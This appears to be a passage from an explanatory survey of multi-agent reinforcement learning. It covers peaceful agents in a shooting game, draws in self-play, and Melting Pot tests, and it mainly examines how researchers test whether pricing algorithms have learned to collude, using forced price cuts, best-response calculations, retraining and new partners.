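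| 4. High, with boxes | As in variant 2, plus 100 for a kill and −100 for dying | One is left | Played erratically; kills rose slowly but stayed close to 0 |

Fanti calls the agents in variants 2 and 3 "pacifist". The rewards explain much of this behavior. In those variants, a kill earns nothing and ends the episode, so the killer stops earning 1 point per step. With Fanti's discount factor of 0.99, another 300 steps of peace would be worth about 95 points, so an agent that kills its opponent early gives up nearly everything it could earn. The game is far from zero-sum, because both agents earn a point for every step in which neither dies. In variant 1, the survivor keeps earning points after a kill, so it loses no reward by killing and removes a rival that might attack it or take the health items. This may be why the variant with the least competitive label had the most killing.

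Even the 100-point kill reward in variant 4 is a weaker incentive than it seems. With 300 steps left, an agent that starts a fight to the death would have to win more than about 95 percent of such fights to do better than by waiting. Fanti lists this as a design flaw, since surviving can earn much more than the kill reward. Late in the episode, agents have little income left to lose, so those in variant 4 might have gained by fighting. But they were also bad at staying in the safe zone and collecting health items, so their low kill count may partly reflect poor learning.

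The evidence consists of training curves and Fanti's observations of the trained agents playing. It shows that the agents in variant 2 used the weapon selectively. They used it constantly when nobody was in range and almost stopped when an opponent came close, so they had not simply lost the attack action. It is unclear whether they would have retaliated if attacked, or whether the threat of retaliation contributed to their restraint. Given the rewards, they didn't need that threat to keep the peace. A forced-deviation test would show how they respond to an attack.

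A low kill count is not enough to identify pacifists. Fanti also ran the game with two teams of two, and kills per episode again stayed below 1. But in the team games with low and medium competitiveness, the agents almost always attacked opponents in range. They met less often because they had spread out into different corners of the room, sometimes outside the safe zone. Fanti suggests they had learned that standing near others was dangerous.

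### How learners stagnate together

Coevolution is an older method related to self-play. It keeps a population of players, has them play one another, and replaces the worst with slightly altered copies of the best. In both methods, a player's score depends on opponents that are also changing, so the average score stays the same whether everyone improves equally or nobody improves. In the late 1990s, the computer scientists Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack described how coevolving players can settle into what they called mediocre stable states, where the players stop improving well short of good play.

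A population of idle bots could be in such a state. A skilled attacker would beat all the others, but a small random change to an idle bot is more likely to produce a clumsy attacker, which wastes its ammunition or gets killed. Clumsy attackers score worse than idle bots and disappear before skilled ones can develop from them, so the population stays idle without any bot enforcing a truce.

Draws can also remove the information that learning depends on. Many programs learn by policy gradients, which means that after each game they adjust the probability of the moves they made in proportion to

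R − b,

where R is the result (1, 0 or −1) and b, the baseline, is roughly the result they expected. A move that led to a better result than expected becomes more likely. If every game is a draw, R is always 0. With b = 0, nothing changes. With b = 0.1, the program marks down every move it made by the same amount, and these changes cancel out on average. It learns nothing about which moves are better.

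This is a practical problem for the developers of language models, who now use self-play in games to improve general reasoning. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, reported draw rates from such training in October 2026. They compared training on three hand-written games (noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a trading game) with training on 29 families of games, 26 of them based on new games written by a language model. The table gives the percentage of games drawn in the first and last 20 of 200 training steps, with the same method of setting the baseline throughout:

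| Model | Three games, start | Three games, end | 29 families, start | 29 families, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 7.1 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 9.5 | 30.7 | 4.2 | 15.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 12.7 | 29.4 | 3.4 | 10.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 9.9 | 30.7 | 3.0 | 12.5 |

With three games, draws rose to between a quarter and a third of the total. Li and colleagues attribute this to models learning to play a small, fixed set of games to a draw. Playing to a draw is correct in noughts and crosses, but the figures pool the three games, so we can't tell how many of the draws came from that game. With the wider set, the rates roughly doubled or more but stayed at about 15 percent or less. With Li and colleagues' own method of setting the baseline, the smallest model's rate fell from 7.4 to 5.3 percent, while the others ended between 11 and 14 percent.

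They also screened out games likely to produce too many draws. Two simple bots that tried to maximise their scores had to reach a decisive result in at least a quarter of their games. In the trading games, each player values the goods differently, and the winner is the one whose holdings gain more in value. If both players knew all the values, neither would accept a trade that helped the other to win, and refusing to trade would be correct play. The instructions to the model that wrote the games therefore require trades that raise the value of both players' holdings, because otherwise "a rational pair never trades and every game is a draw." Such a trade still brings one player closer to winning than the other, but since the values are private, both can expect to come out ahead.

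### Choosing not to fight and being unable to

An aggressive newcomer can reveal whether peaceful agents are choosing not to fight, have forgotten how, or never learned.

In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built a large set of tests on this principle. Melting Pot contains 21 small game worlds. Researchers train a group of agents together in one of them, stop their learning, and then place them among unfamiliar bots that Leibo and colleagues trained to behave in particular ways. In some tests, the agents outnumber the bots.

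One of the worlds is an orchard with 16 players. Apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers, so everyone has to leave some apples on the trees. Players can also fire a beam at one another. In one test, 14 residents are joined by two visiting bots that harvest without restraint and are especially prone to firing the beam. In a harder test, six such bots join ten residents. The residents do best if they keep harvesting carefully and fire at visitors that come too close to a patch. Residents that had learned restraint but forgotten how to use the beam would lose their orchard.

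Fighting back isn't always the right answer, though. Another world is based on the game of chicken, in which each player acts as a dove or a hawk:

| | Other plays dove | Other plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Dove earns | 3 | 2 |
| Hawk earns | 5 | 0 |

When three hawks visit five residents, a resident that meets a hawk earns 2 by giving way and 0 by fighting. Giving way is therefore the best response, and a resident that does it hasn't necessarily forgotten anything. But if the residents always play dove, a hawk earns 5 from every meeting and has no incentive to change. In a further test, the trained agents become the visitors, and the residents are bots that play dove until someone plays hawk against them, then play hawk against everyone they meet. These bots can fight, but because they don't single out the offender, one hawk move soon leads them all to fight each other.

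Leibo and colleagues trained "prosocial" versions of three learning algorithms by having the players share their rewards, which removes any reason to exploit one another. In two worlds based on coordination games, prosocial versions of two of the algorithms did about as well in training as the ordinary versions, but with unfamiliar bots their scores were much closer to those of an agent that moves at random. The researchers explain that these agents had practised only cooperative strategies, so defectors could exploit them. But in a world where players have to clean a river so that apples will grow, only the prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random.

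A low score in such a test can have several causes. Residents of the orchard might do badly because they never fire at the visitors, because they fire and miss, or because they react to them by stripping the trees. Distinguishing these causes requires examining the residents' actions as well as their scores. Their score without visitors is also needed for comparison, since they may have been bad at harvesting all along.

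Historians of war face a similar problem when two armies stop shooting, because soldiers who have run out of ammunition or energy are as quiet as soldiers who have agreed to a truce. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, examines the informal truces of the First World War, in which British and German units that faced each other for long periods often avoided doing serious harm. The game was not zero-sum for the soldiers, because both sides could stay alive. The accounts Axelrod collected show that in many places the soldiers were still able to fight. They displayed their abilities, as when German snipers fired at the wall of a cottage until they had cut a hole in it. They also retaliated when the other side broke the truce, sometimes with two or three shots for every one they received. Fanti's pacifists gave a little evidence that they could still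 fight when they went on striking at boxes and empty space, but no evidence that they would retaliate.

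## What a forced price cut can and cannot show

When agents have stopped competing, those that would retaliate against a rival for competing again look the same as those that would not. Researchers therefore make one agent compete and observe the response. In pricing research, they usually force one program to cut its price. The response to such a cut was the most striking evidence in the 2020 pricing experiment, and much of the dispute over learned collusion is about how to interpret it.

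### Running the test

A forced-deviation test on two pricing programs goes as follows:

1. Freeze both programs by switching off learning and exploration, so that their responses can come only from what they have already learned.
2. Let them play until they settle on constant prices or a repeating cycle.
3. Make one program charge a lower price for one period while the other plays as usual.
4. Give control back to the first program and record both prices until they settle again.
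5. Calculate whether the cut paid.

For the last step, let πₖ be what the program that made the cut earns k periods later, and let π*ₖ be what it would have earned in that period without the cut. The cut changes its discounted profit by

V = (π₀ − π*₀) + δ(π₁ − π*₁) + δ²(π₂ − π*₂) + …

and is unprofitable if V is negative.

The result can depend on which price cut is forced. Calvano and colleagues focused on the cut with the largest immediate gain, but they also tried every other possible cut, and cuts that lasted five periods. Price cycles complicate the test because the rival's price may be about to fall anyway. Calvano and colleagues forced the cut at every point of a cycle and averaged the results. Arslan and colleagues instead compared the disturbed market with an undisturbed copy run alongside it.

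If punishment is what keeps prices high, the rival should charge less after the cut than it otherwise would, by enough and for long enough to make V negative. Prices then recover after one period of punishment under win-stay, lose-shift, but never under grim trigger. The pattern in 2020 reminded Calvano and colleagues of the "stick-and-carrot" strategies that the economist Dilip Abreu described in 1986, in which a short, harsh punishment leads back to cooperation. But the programs punished less harshly than they could have, and their prices recovered more gradually.

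A return to the high price after a forced cut is not by itself evidence of punishment, because two sellers that always charge the high price return to it fastest.

### A pair that passes without colluding

Even the whole pattern, with a response, a recovery and an unprofitable cut, can come from strategies that are not in equilibrium. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, constructed an example from the logit market of 2020, with only two prices available: the static Nash price (low) and the monopoly price (high). Each firm earns 0.3375 when both charge the high price and 0.2229 when both charge the low one. If only one firm charges the low price, it earns 0.3679 and the other earns 0.1180. The firms follow these strategies:

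| Last period | Firm 1 now charges | Firm 2 now charges |
|---|---|---|
| Both charged high | High | High |
| Only firm 1 charged low | Low | Low |
| Only firm 2 charged low | High | High |
| Both charged low | High | High |

Suppose a researcher forces firm 1 to cut its price. Firm 1 gains 0.0304 that period. In the next period both firms charge the low price, which reduces firm 1's profit by 0.1146, and then both return to the high price. The cut is unprofitable for any discount factor δ above about 0.27, so the pair appears to have a working punishment.

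But firm 1 never punishes firm 2. Firm 2 could charge the low price forever and earn 0.3679 per period instead of 0.3375, for a present value of 7.36 instead of 6.75 at δ = 0.95. Firm 2 keeps its price high only because it misses this opportunity, which makes its restraint spurious in Calvano and colleagues' sense.

Forcing each firm to cut in turn would expose this pair, because nothing happens when firm 2 cuts. But this test would not be enough in general. With 15 prices, the number of possible pairs of strategies has 530 digits, and a firm can deviate in many ways besides cutting once and returning to its old strategy. In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud let one algorithm learn to exploit a rival whose strategy was fixed. The profitable deviation it found depended on the history of play and was not a one-period undercut.

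Den Boer and colleagues also object to averaging across runs. If rivals cut their prices sharply in half of the runs and do nothing in the rest, the average will still show a price war. They argue that researchers should define a reward-punishment scheme formally and count how many runs meet the definition. They also recommend testing permanent price cuts and increases as well as brief cuts. The 2020 paper showed how the responses were distributed across runs, but it did not count how many runs showed the complete pattern.

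With only two prices, den Boer and colleagues could enumerate the equilibria. They ran 1,000 pairs of Q-learning programs and examined each pair's final strategies. In 41 percent of runs both programs had learned win-stay, lose-shift, and in 2.4 percent both had learned grim trigger. In another 3.6 percent both always charged the low price, and the remaining 53 percent of runs did not end in equilibrium. Yet both programs charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, so at least 30 of those 75 percentage points came from runs that did not end in a collusive equilibrium. Den Boer and colleagues do not claim that the same holds with 15 prices, where they could not enumerate the equilibria. For that market, the best-reply calculations of 2020 are stronger evidence than the forced cuts.

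### How long collusion takes to learn

Den Boer and colleagues also argue that this kind of collusion develops too late to matter to a firm. With δ = 0.95, all profits after period 165 add less than 0.1 percent to the firm's discounted total, but the 2020 programs took at least 400,000 periods to settle. On average, they chose their prices at random in more than 164 of the first 165 periods.

Those random prices earned 0.2799 per period, well above the competitive profit of 0.2229, but only because most of the 15 available prices were above the static Nash price. When den Boer and colleagues spread the prices evenly around the Nash price, random choices earned 0.1723.

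Learning is slow partly because the programs explore. When a rival mostly chooses at random, responding to its last price is pointless, because the response will hardly affect what the rival does next. In the two-price market, win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium only when the programs explore less than 29 percent of the time, which happened after 12,308 periods. To learn this strategy, both programs usually have to try the high price in the same period by chance. The probability of this was 2.1 percent per period when the strategy first became an equilibrium and had fallen to 0.008 percent by period 40,000.

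A discount factor of 0.95 is very low for sellers that change prices often. At an annual interest rate of 3.7 percent, a seller that sets prices daily would have a discount factor of about 0.9999, which extends the relevant horizon to 84,516 periods. Den Boer and colleagues found that as the discount factor approached 1, the share of two-price runs that ended in a collusive equilibrium fell to zero. At 0.9999, a firm could also earn more by replacing its Q-learner with a version of EXP3. Two Q-learners each earned 0.49 over the relevant horizon, on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit. When one firm switched to EXP3, it earned 0.62 and its rival earned 0.26.

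The final version of *Artificial Collusion*, published online in the journal Management Science in June 2026, concludes that Q-learners need so long to reach a collusive equilibrium that it is "irrelevant to the firm's objective." Such slow learning is a reason to doubt that firms would profit from letting Q-learners train in a live market. It isn't evidence of whether a trained pair will punish a price cut, and the objection is weaker for faster learning methods such as the ones Frick tested.

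### Price wars after price increases

In *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, Epivent and Lambin (2024) found that the programs of 2020 respond to price increases, as well as price cuts, with price wars. A rival has no obvious reason to punish a price increase, because it gains customers from it. The programs could also settle on prices that left both worse off than the static Nash outcome, and then punish moves away from those prices. Lambin argues elsewhere that the apparent punishment schemes are spurious and that high prices come from programs learning simultaneously.

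Calvano and colleagues replied in 2023 that the collusion is still genuine, because grim trigger also punishes higher prices. The usual version of grim trigger does, since any departure from the agreed price starts the punishment, though Harrington's wording covers only lower prices. Epivent and Lambin accept that such behaviour can be an equilibrium. If a program's rival is about to drop its price to 1.55, the program's best reply for that period is about 1.51, whatever caused the drop. If each program expects the other to drop its price after any surprise, both can therefore be right to drop their own.

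But Calvano and colleagues also call the behaviour "puzzling" in programs that learn purely by trial and error, and say it needs more research. Their reply shows that a price war after an increase is compatible with collusion, but not that the programs respond in order to protect high prices. A pair that defends prices below the Nash level is clearly not protecting high prices.

### An audit of 1,024 pairs

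Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (October 2026) applied several of these tests to the same frozen programs in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs in the 15-price market for 2 million periods each, then forced one program in each pair to charge a different price for one period. One set of trials used the price that would earn that program the most immediately, and the other used the monopoly price, which was usually an increase.

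The forced cuts reproduced the 2020 pattern. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, by an average of 0.303 from a starting level of 1.775. In 1,006 pairs, both prices returned to their earlier level or cycle, after 4.7 periods on average. The response and the recovery appear in nearly every pair, which resolves much of the concern about averages.

The cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92 percent. On average it gained 0.035 in the first period and lost 0.208 afterwards, so V was −0.173. In the other 78 pairs, the rival's response was too mild to cancel the gain.

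Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained their programs for a fixed time, restarting them from random prices every 10,000 periods. To check whether this mattered, they trained five more pairs under the original rules, and all five showed the same pattern.

A forced price increase had almost the same effect as a cut. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival dropped its price, to about 1.51 on average, and prices then recovered. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a punishment rule may react to increases, but they argue that if a rival responds to a move towards the monopoly price just as it does to an undercut, its response carries no information about what provoked it.

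The 2020 results suggest a possible reason for this. Calvano and colleagues reported the average percentage by which the rival lowered its price, separately for each price that pairs had settled on. For forced cuts to 1.58, converting the percentages into prices gives these figures:

| Price the pair had settled on | Rival's reduction | Rival's next price |
|---|---|---|
| 1.70 | 10% | 1.53 |
| 1.78 | 13% | 1.55 |
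| 1.85 | 16% | 1.55 |
| 1.93 | 19% | 1.56 |

The rival moved to a price of about 1.55 wherever it had started. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that the best price against an opponent that chooses at random is close to that, at 1.58. Most of a trained program's experience of unusual situations comes from early in training, when its opponent was choosing largely at random. The price of about 1.55 may therefore be little more than the program's default in such situations.

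This would explain why a tiny cut sends both programs' prices far below the cut price, which Calvano and colleagues thought a mere return to a resting point could not do. It would also explain why prices drop after an increase. It could even explain the link they found between harsher punishment and higher profit, because programs that settle on higher prices have further to fall to the same default. All this is conjecture, and the averages may hide different responses in individual runs.

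A default price could still deter price cuts, because a punishment that a program learned by accident reduces a deviating rival's profit as much as any other. But to deter them all, the response must make every deviation unprofitable, including ones that last several periods, and the one-period test cannot show whether it does. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated that the best possible plan against the frozen rival would raise a program's profit by 17.5 percent on average.

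### Why prices come back

When two frozen programs have a one-period memory, the last pair of prices determines the next. There are only 225 possible pairs, so the prices must eventually repeat. They end in an attractor, which is either a single fixed pair or a cycle of several pairs.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso followed each trained pair from all 225 starting points. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs (89 percent), all the starting points led to the same attractor. Such a pair will therefore return to its usual prices after any disturbance. In the 2020 experiment, Calvano and colleagues found nearly the same thing in 92 percent of sessions and took it as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation.

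Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the programs are merely returning to a resting point and that a trigger rule doesn't do this. But in a market with two prices, win-stay, lose-shift returns to the high price from all four starting points and still punishes undercutting. The mismatched pair that den Boer and colleagues constructed also has only one attractor. A single attractor therefore makes the recovery uninformative, but it doesn't rule out punishment.

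To see how often prices would recover without any learning, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled the tables of another 1,024 pairs with random values. They disturbed each pair from five starting points and did the same with the trained pairs:

| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which prices returned | 5,079 of 5,120 (99.2%) | 3,605 of 5,120 (70.4%) |
| Average periods until they returned | 5.14 | 14.08 |
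| Average number of attractors | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Share of starting points that lead to the main attractor | 99.3% | 77.5% |

Training clearly makes a difference, because the trained pairs return more reliably and much faster. But a return is weak evidence that any particular pair has learned to punish. Suppose we think a pair is equally likely to be a true punisher that always returns to its usual prices or a pair of random tables. If we then see its prices return, the probability that it is a punisher becomes

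(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.704) = 0.587,

or about 59 percent. If returns from five starting points were independent, they would raise the figure to 85 percent. They aren't independent, since all five depend on the same two tables.

Random tables are also a weak comparison for the punishment hypothesis, because nobody proposes that trained programs behave randomly. A more serious alternative is a pair like the one den Boer and colleagues constructed, in which only one firm punishes. That pair always returns after a forced cut, so if the two explanations started at even odds, observing a return would leave them at 50 percent each. A return is evidence against grim trigger, because its punishment never ends.

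The rival's response and the losses from the cut are more informative than the recovery. A better test would therefore compare how often random pairs produce the complete pattern, in which the rival lowers its price, the cut is unprofitable, and prices recover. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compared only the recoveries.

### Punishers built by hand

A table with 225 situations and 15 prices can hold a clear punishment rule, so the table's size does not explain why the trained programs failed to learn one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed this by writing two such rules into tables of the same size. One charges the Nash price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold, and otherwise cooperates. The other starts punishing in the same way but never stops. It needs no extra memory, because its own last price shows whether it is already punishing.

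They tested a forgiving rule and an unforgiving one against a scripted rival that cooperated, charged the lowest available price for five periods, and then cooperated again. The forgiving rule punished for exactly five periods, and the unforgiving one punished permanently.

When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso plotted the tables, the hand-written rules formed clean bands of high and low prices, while the learned ones looked like scattered dots. This shows that the programs did not learn a tidy rule, though they had room to learn one. It is weaker evidence that they did not learn to punish at all, because a low price loses a rival money whether or not the prices around it in the table form a pattern.

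### Subtracting an ordinary best response

A rival may also lower its price after a forced cut simply because a lower price now earns it more. In the logit market, the best one-period reply to a price of 1.92 is 1.66, and the best reply to 1.66 is about 1.55. If its competitor cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66, a seller that cared only about current profit would lower its own price by about 0.11. The forced-deviation test would misclassify this ordinary competitive response as retaliation.

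Arslan and colleagues developed a correction for this in the experiment on keeping and changing partners. They forced one agent's price to four steps below its rival's, on a scale of 33 prices, and compared the next 25 rounds with an undisturbed copy of the market. The raw response, E, is the number of steps by which the rival's price was lower in the disturbed market, added up over all the rounds. They then calculated the same sum for an imaginary seller that always makes the best one-period reply to the prices the deviating agent actually charged. This gives E_myopic, and the corrected measure is

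E_net = E − E_myopic.

For example, if the rival's price is three steps below normal in the first round after the cut, two steps below in the next, and then back to normal, E is 5. If the imaginary seller's price would have been one step below normal in each of those two rounds, E_myopic is 2 and E_net is 3.

The correction also has to cope with sellers that follow the best reply slowly. Arslan and colleagues proved that if the rival's price is a delayed or smoothed version of the best one-period reply, then over a long enough period

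E_net = (G − 1) × E_myopic,

where G is the total size of its response relative to the best reply. A rival that makes half of the adjustment at once and half a round later has G = 1, so its net score is zero. A rival that reacts twice as strongly has G = 2 and a net score equal to E_myopic.

In the four conditions where agents could see their rival's prices, the average scores were as follows:

| Condition | Raw response | Net response | Share removed |
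|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed partner, no messages | 6.99 | 3.61 | 48% |
| Reshuffled partners, no messages | 4.85 | 1.40 | 71% |
| Fixed partner, messages | 3.47 | 1.69 | 51% |
| Reshuffled partners, messages | 5.16 | −2.04 | More than all |

These percentages are somewhat too high. The agents' tables sort prices into only four bands, and in 43 percent of trials the forced cut left the price in the same band, so the rival could not detect it. The correction still subtracts a best reply in those trials, because the imaginary seller sees the exact price. When the rival could detect the cut, the correction removed 40, 50 and 32 percent of the response in the first three conditions.

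The correction can also remove some real punishment, because a rival that punishes may keep the deviating agent's price low for longer, which increases the best reply that the researchers subtract. The net score is also imprecise. When Arslan and colleagues repeated one run on another computer with a different random seed, the score changed from 0.44 to −2.78.

A harsh punishment would still be easy to see. After a four-step cut from the monopoly price, the best one-period reply is only one step lower than before, whereas grim trigger would lower the price by 20 steps. In simulations, grim trigger kept a net score above 100. The correction matters here because these agents respond so mildly that ordinary competition accounts for much of their response.

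In the 2020 experiment, when one program cut its price from 1.78 to 1.74, the best one-period reply fell by less than 0.02, but the rival's price dropped by about 0.23. Ordinary best replies therefore explain little of the drop. They cannot explain the response to price increases either, since a seller maximising today's profit would raise its price when its competitor did. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that their programs' responses to a rival's price had an average correlation of 0.18 with the best one-period reply. They treat this as evidence against punishment, but a program that is punishing its rival has no reason to choose that reply. The low correlation mainly suggests that these programs were not competing in the ordinary way.

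A forced price cut tests very little in markets where customers are slow to switch to the cheaper product. Arslan and colleagues calculate that if the 4 in the logit demand formula were replaced by a number slightly below 2, no cut from the monopoly price would raise a firm's one-period profit by even 10 percent. Firms would then gain little from undercutting, so punishment would hardly be needed to deter it.

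## Tests with best responses, new partners and removed information

A forced price cut tests only one of the many ways a seller can deviate. The seller could also cut its price for five periods, alternate between two prices, or wait until its rival's price is unusually high. Researchers can cover all of these at once by calculating the best possible strategy against a trained program. They can also give the program a new partner, or train it without the information it would need to punish a rival.

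### Calculating the best response

Freezing one program turns the game into a problem for a single decision-maker. In the 15-price market, the frozen program's table fixes its next price in each of the 225 situations. Every price p that the other seller might choose therefore leads to a known profit and a known next situation. The value of a situation s to a seller that plays perfectly from then on is

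V(s) = max over p of [ profit from p in s + δ · V(next situation) ].

Value iteration computes V by starting with V = 0 everywhere and applying this formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. The best-response gain is V at the settled prices minus what the trained program earns there. Effective punishment should bring this gain close to zero.

The results of such calculations seem to conflict. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues reported that the programs lost an average of 0.2 percent of profit by falling short of a best reply on the path. In their audit of frozen pairs, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the best strategy against its partner would raise a program's profit by 17.5 percent on average and by 93.7 percent at most. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs had nothing to gain, and only one pair consisted of two such programs.

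Part of the gap comes from training. In the five pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained under the original stopping rule, the average gain was 10.4 percent. But the calculations also seem to measure different things. Calvano and colleagues say they found the true value of each price by solving a system of linear equations. The equations are linear only if the program's later prices are fixed in advance, because choosing the best later price would put a maximum into them. This fits Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's reading that the procedure changes one price and then assumes the program goes back to its own strategy.

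An example shows how much such a check can miss. Suppose a seller's rival always charges a high price. The seller earns 3 by charging the same high price, 5 by charging a low price, and nothing by selling at cost. Its strategy is to charge the high price, except that after charging the low price it sells at cost for one period. With δ = 0.95, charging the high price forever is worth 3 / 0.05 = 60. One cut, followed by the seller's usual strategy, is worth

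5 + 0.95 × 0 + 0.95² × 60 = 59.15.

The cut looks unprofitable, so a one-step check at the settled price detects no problem. Yet the seller could earn 5 / 0.05 = 100 by charging the low price forever. The rival doesn't respond to the cut, and the seller misses this opportunity because of its own strange reaction to it.

Checking every situation would reveal the mistake. After a low price, selling at cost is worth 57, while one more low price is worth 5 + 0.95 × 57 = 59.15. Calvano and colleagues checked all 225 situations and found an average loss of 1.8 percent. Such small losses add up if a better plan can avoid one in every period. At δ = 0.95, the weights on present and future periods add up to 20, so one-step gains that average 0.875 percent of total discounted profit produce a gain of 17.5 percent. The 2020 and 2026 figures are therefore compatible, as long as the best plans leave the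 settled path and stay in situations that the programs handle badly.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso explain that there are so many such situations because, as exploration fades, the programs keep visiting the same few situations and most of the table stays almost untrained. Adding more prices should make this worse by spreading the same exploration over more situations. With training fixed at 2 million periods, the collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200. In the 2020 experiment, where training continued until behaviour was stable, the profit gain was still 70 percent with 100 prices, so the length of training probably matters too.

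### What a gain means

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the programs deter only "the deviation no optimizer would choose," and that prices stay high because no program tries the profitable deviations. The size of the gain from deviating complicates this reading. In the logit market, two sellers that both charge 1.78 earn about 0.323 each. If one kept charging 1.78 whatever the other did, the other could permanently cut its price to about 1.61 and earn 0.355, or 10 percent more.

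The audit's average gain is much larger than 10 percent, although the rivals in the audit do react.

Some pairs had higher or unequal prices, which offer larger gains, but the best plans probably also involve something cleverer than undercutting. A rival with an erratic table may charge even more than usual in some situations, and a perfect planner can steer it into them. Such a plan shows that the rival's strategy is badly trained, but it is weaker evidence that a seller could simply undercut its rival without retaliation. It would be useful to calculate the gain from permanent undercutting separately.

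Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, used the same calculation to measure how well a trained program does when its partner plays a best response. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning programs in the logit market. Some programs still colluded with a partner that optimised against them, while others let the partner take most of the profit. Programs that used the upper confidence bound method were often easy to exploit, even though they had colluded with their training partners.

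Luo and colleagues illustrate the difference with tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the rival's last move. Suppose a tit-for-tat seller has trained with one that always charges the high price. Neither cuts its price, so they look equally cooperative. A patient optimiser would keep its price high against the tit-for-tat seller, because that seller answers every cut with a cut. It would undercut the other seller forever, because that seller never responds. A pair can therefore keep prices high even when only one of the sellers deters price cuts.

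Luo and colleagues also found no credible threats in their trained pairs. A threat is credible if carrying it out is the best choice for whoever made it. Credibility matters less for a frozen program than for a person, because the program will follow its table even if punishing its rival lowers its own payoff. It matters more once the program resumes learning or its owner can replace it.

A best-response gain of zero, meaning that no strategy earns more in the long run, does not prove collusion on its own. But if prices are also above the static Nash level and a cut would raise profit today, the rival's reaction must make cutting unprofitable. This combination would be about the strongest evidence of genuine collusion that a test on frozen programs can provide. Testing only one-period cuts cannot provide it. Frick found that most profitable cuts gained only hundredths of a percent, but this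 does not show how much a longer plan would gain.

A positive gain can also mislead, because the test holds the partner's strategy fixed. If the partner is still learning, the same plan may work for a week and then start a price war.

### Retraining one program

Investigators may not be able to read a program's table, especially if the program is a neural network. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* replaces the exact calculation with more training. Courthoud froze one program, reset the other's exploration to its starting level and let it learn again, and the retrained program's profit rose. When Courthoud repeated this against a rival that always charged the static Nash price, the retrained program found nothing better than competing.

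Courthoud therefore treats a gain from retraining as a sign of collusion, whereas Lopes de Moraes and De Losso treat a best-response gain as a sign that deterrence has failed. Both readings are partly right. A gain shows that the old prices were not a best response, which often goes with prices above the competitive level. But if two colluding sellers punished every deviation effectively, a retrained program could not gain by deviating, so Courthoud's test would detect collusion only when the deterrence was flawed.

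Resetting a program in a live market would also be expensive and would require the other sellers to stop learning in the meantime. Courthoud's alternative uses one firm's own records. For each situation and price, it takes the most recent profit and the situation that followed, then trains a new strategy on these data. Programs that saw both firms' past prices became more competitive after this retraining, but their profits did not rise significantly. Courthoud attributes this to overfitting, meaning the new strategy fitted quirks of a small record.

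### Letting everyone compete in turn

In the calculations so far, one seller optimises while the other does not adjust. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, had all the agents optimise in turn. Their simulated market has four power generators connected by a network, with a separate program bidding for each. The market operator buys the cheapest combination of power that the lines can carry. Each program receives data on its own sales and profits and the price at every point in the network, but not the other programs' bids.

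Seredyński and Tsaousoglou trained the programs in 18 versions of the market, which differed in demand, costs and whether the lines had limited capacity. They then picked three versions for closer tests, partly because a generator in each could gain in the short run by changing its bid. These were among the most suspicious cases, so the results do not show how common collusion is.

In the test, called iterated best response, one generator switches to the bid that earns it the most against the others' current bids, then the next does the same, and so on around the group. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou expected that, if the generators were colluding, the first to deviate would initially earn more but end up earning less than they did under the learned bids. They broadly found this in the two low-demand versions but not in the medium-demand one.

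The pattern shows that the agents were competing less than they could, but not why. The two memoryless sellers stuck at 1.80 would pass this test as easily as a cartel, although their high prices came from outdated estimates. If one of them optimises, its profit rises from 0.40 to 0.73. Its rival then undercuts it, and after enough rounds both earn almost nothing.

Forced deviations gave some further support for collusion in the low-demand versions. When one generator began to compete, others temporarily lowered their bids and reduced its profit. In one of these versions, a generator hardly took part, and Seredyński and Tsaousoglou suggest that it was leaving the costly punishment to the others.

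They attribute the high prices in the medium-demand version to structural market power. If the lines into an area are full, a generator inside it can charge high prices without anyone's cooperation. This is probably part of the explanation, but the generator that they forced to compete kept the benefit, so its learned bid was not a best response. The market's structure may have made high bids attractive, and the programs may also have missed a better bid.

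### Giving a program a new partner

A program that has learned a general way to reward and punish rivals might be able to use it with a new partner. Calvano and colleagues tested this in 2020 by rematching trained programs with exploration switched off but learning left on. The profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then rose again as the programs adapted to their new partners. The programs settled at a somewhat lower profit gain than before, in less than a tenth of the time the original training took. Switching exploration back on restored the profit gain to its original level.

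If programs keep learning during a test, the results mix what they learned before it with what they learn during it. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, separated the two by freezing the programs before testing them. Their market had 20 possible prices, and they varied the firms' costs. Pairs that had trained together had average profit gains between 70 and 87 percent. With a new partner from an otherwise identical training run, the programs earned only about the static Nash profit on average. When the new partner also had different costs, the profit gain was 72 percent lower on average than in training. When the programs were allowed to learn again, they slowly recovered much of the lost profit.

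Eschenbaum and colleagues blame overfitting to the training partner. They describe two pairs of programs that had settled on the same high price but responded differently to a forced price cut. When they combined programs from pairs like these, play could end in several ways, none of them at the original high price.

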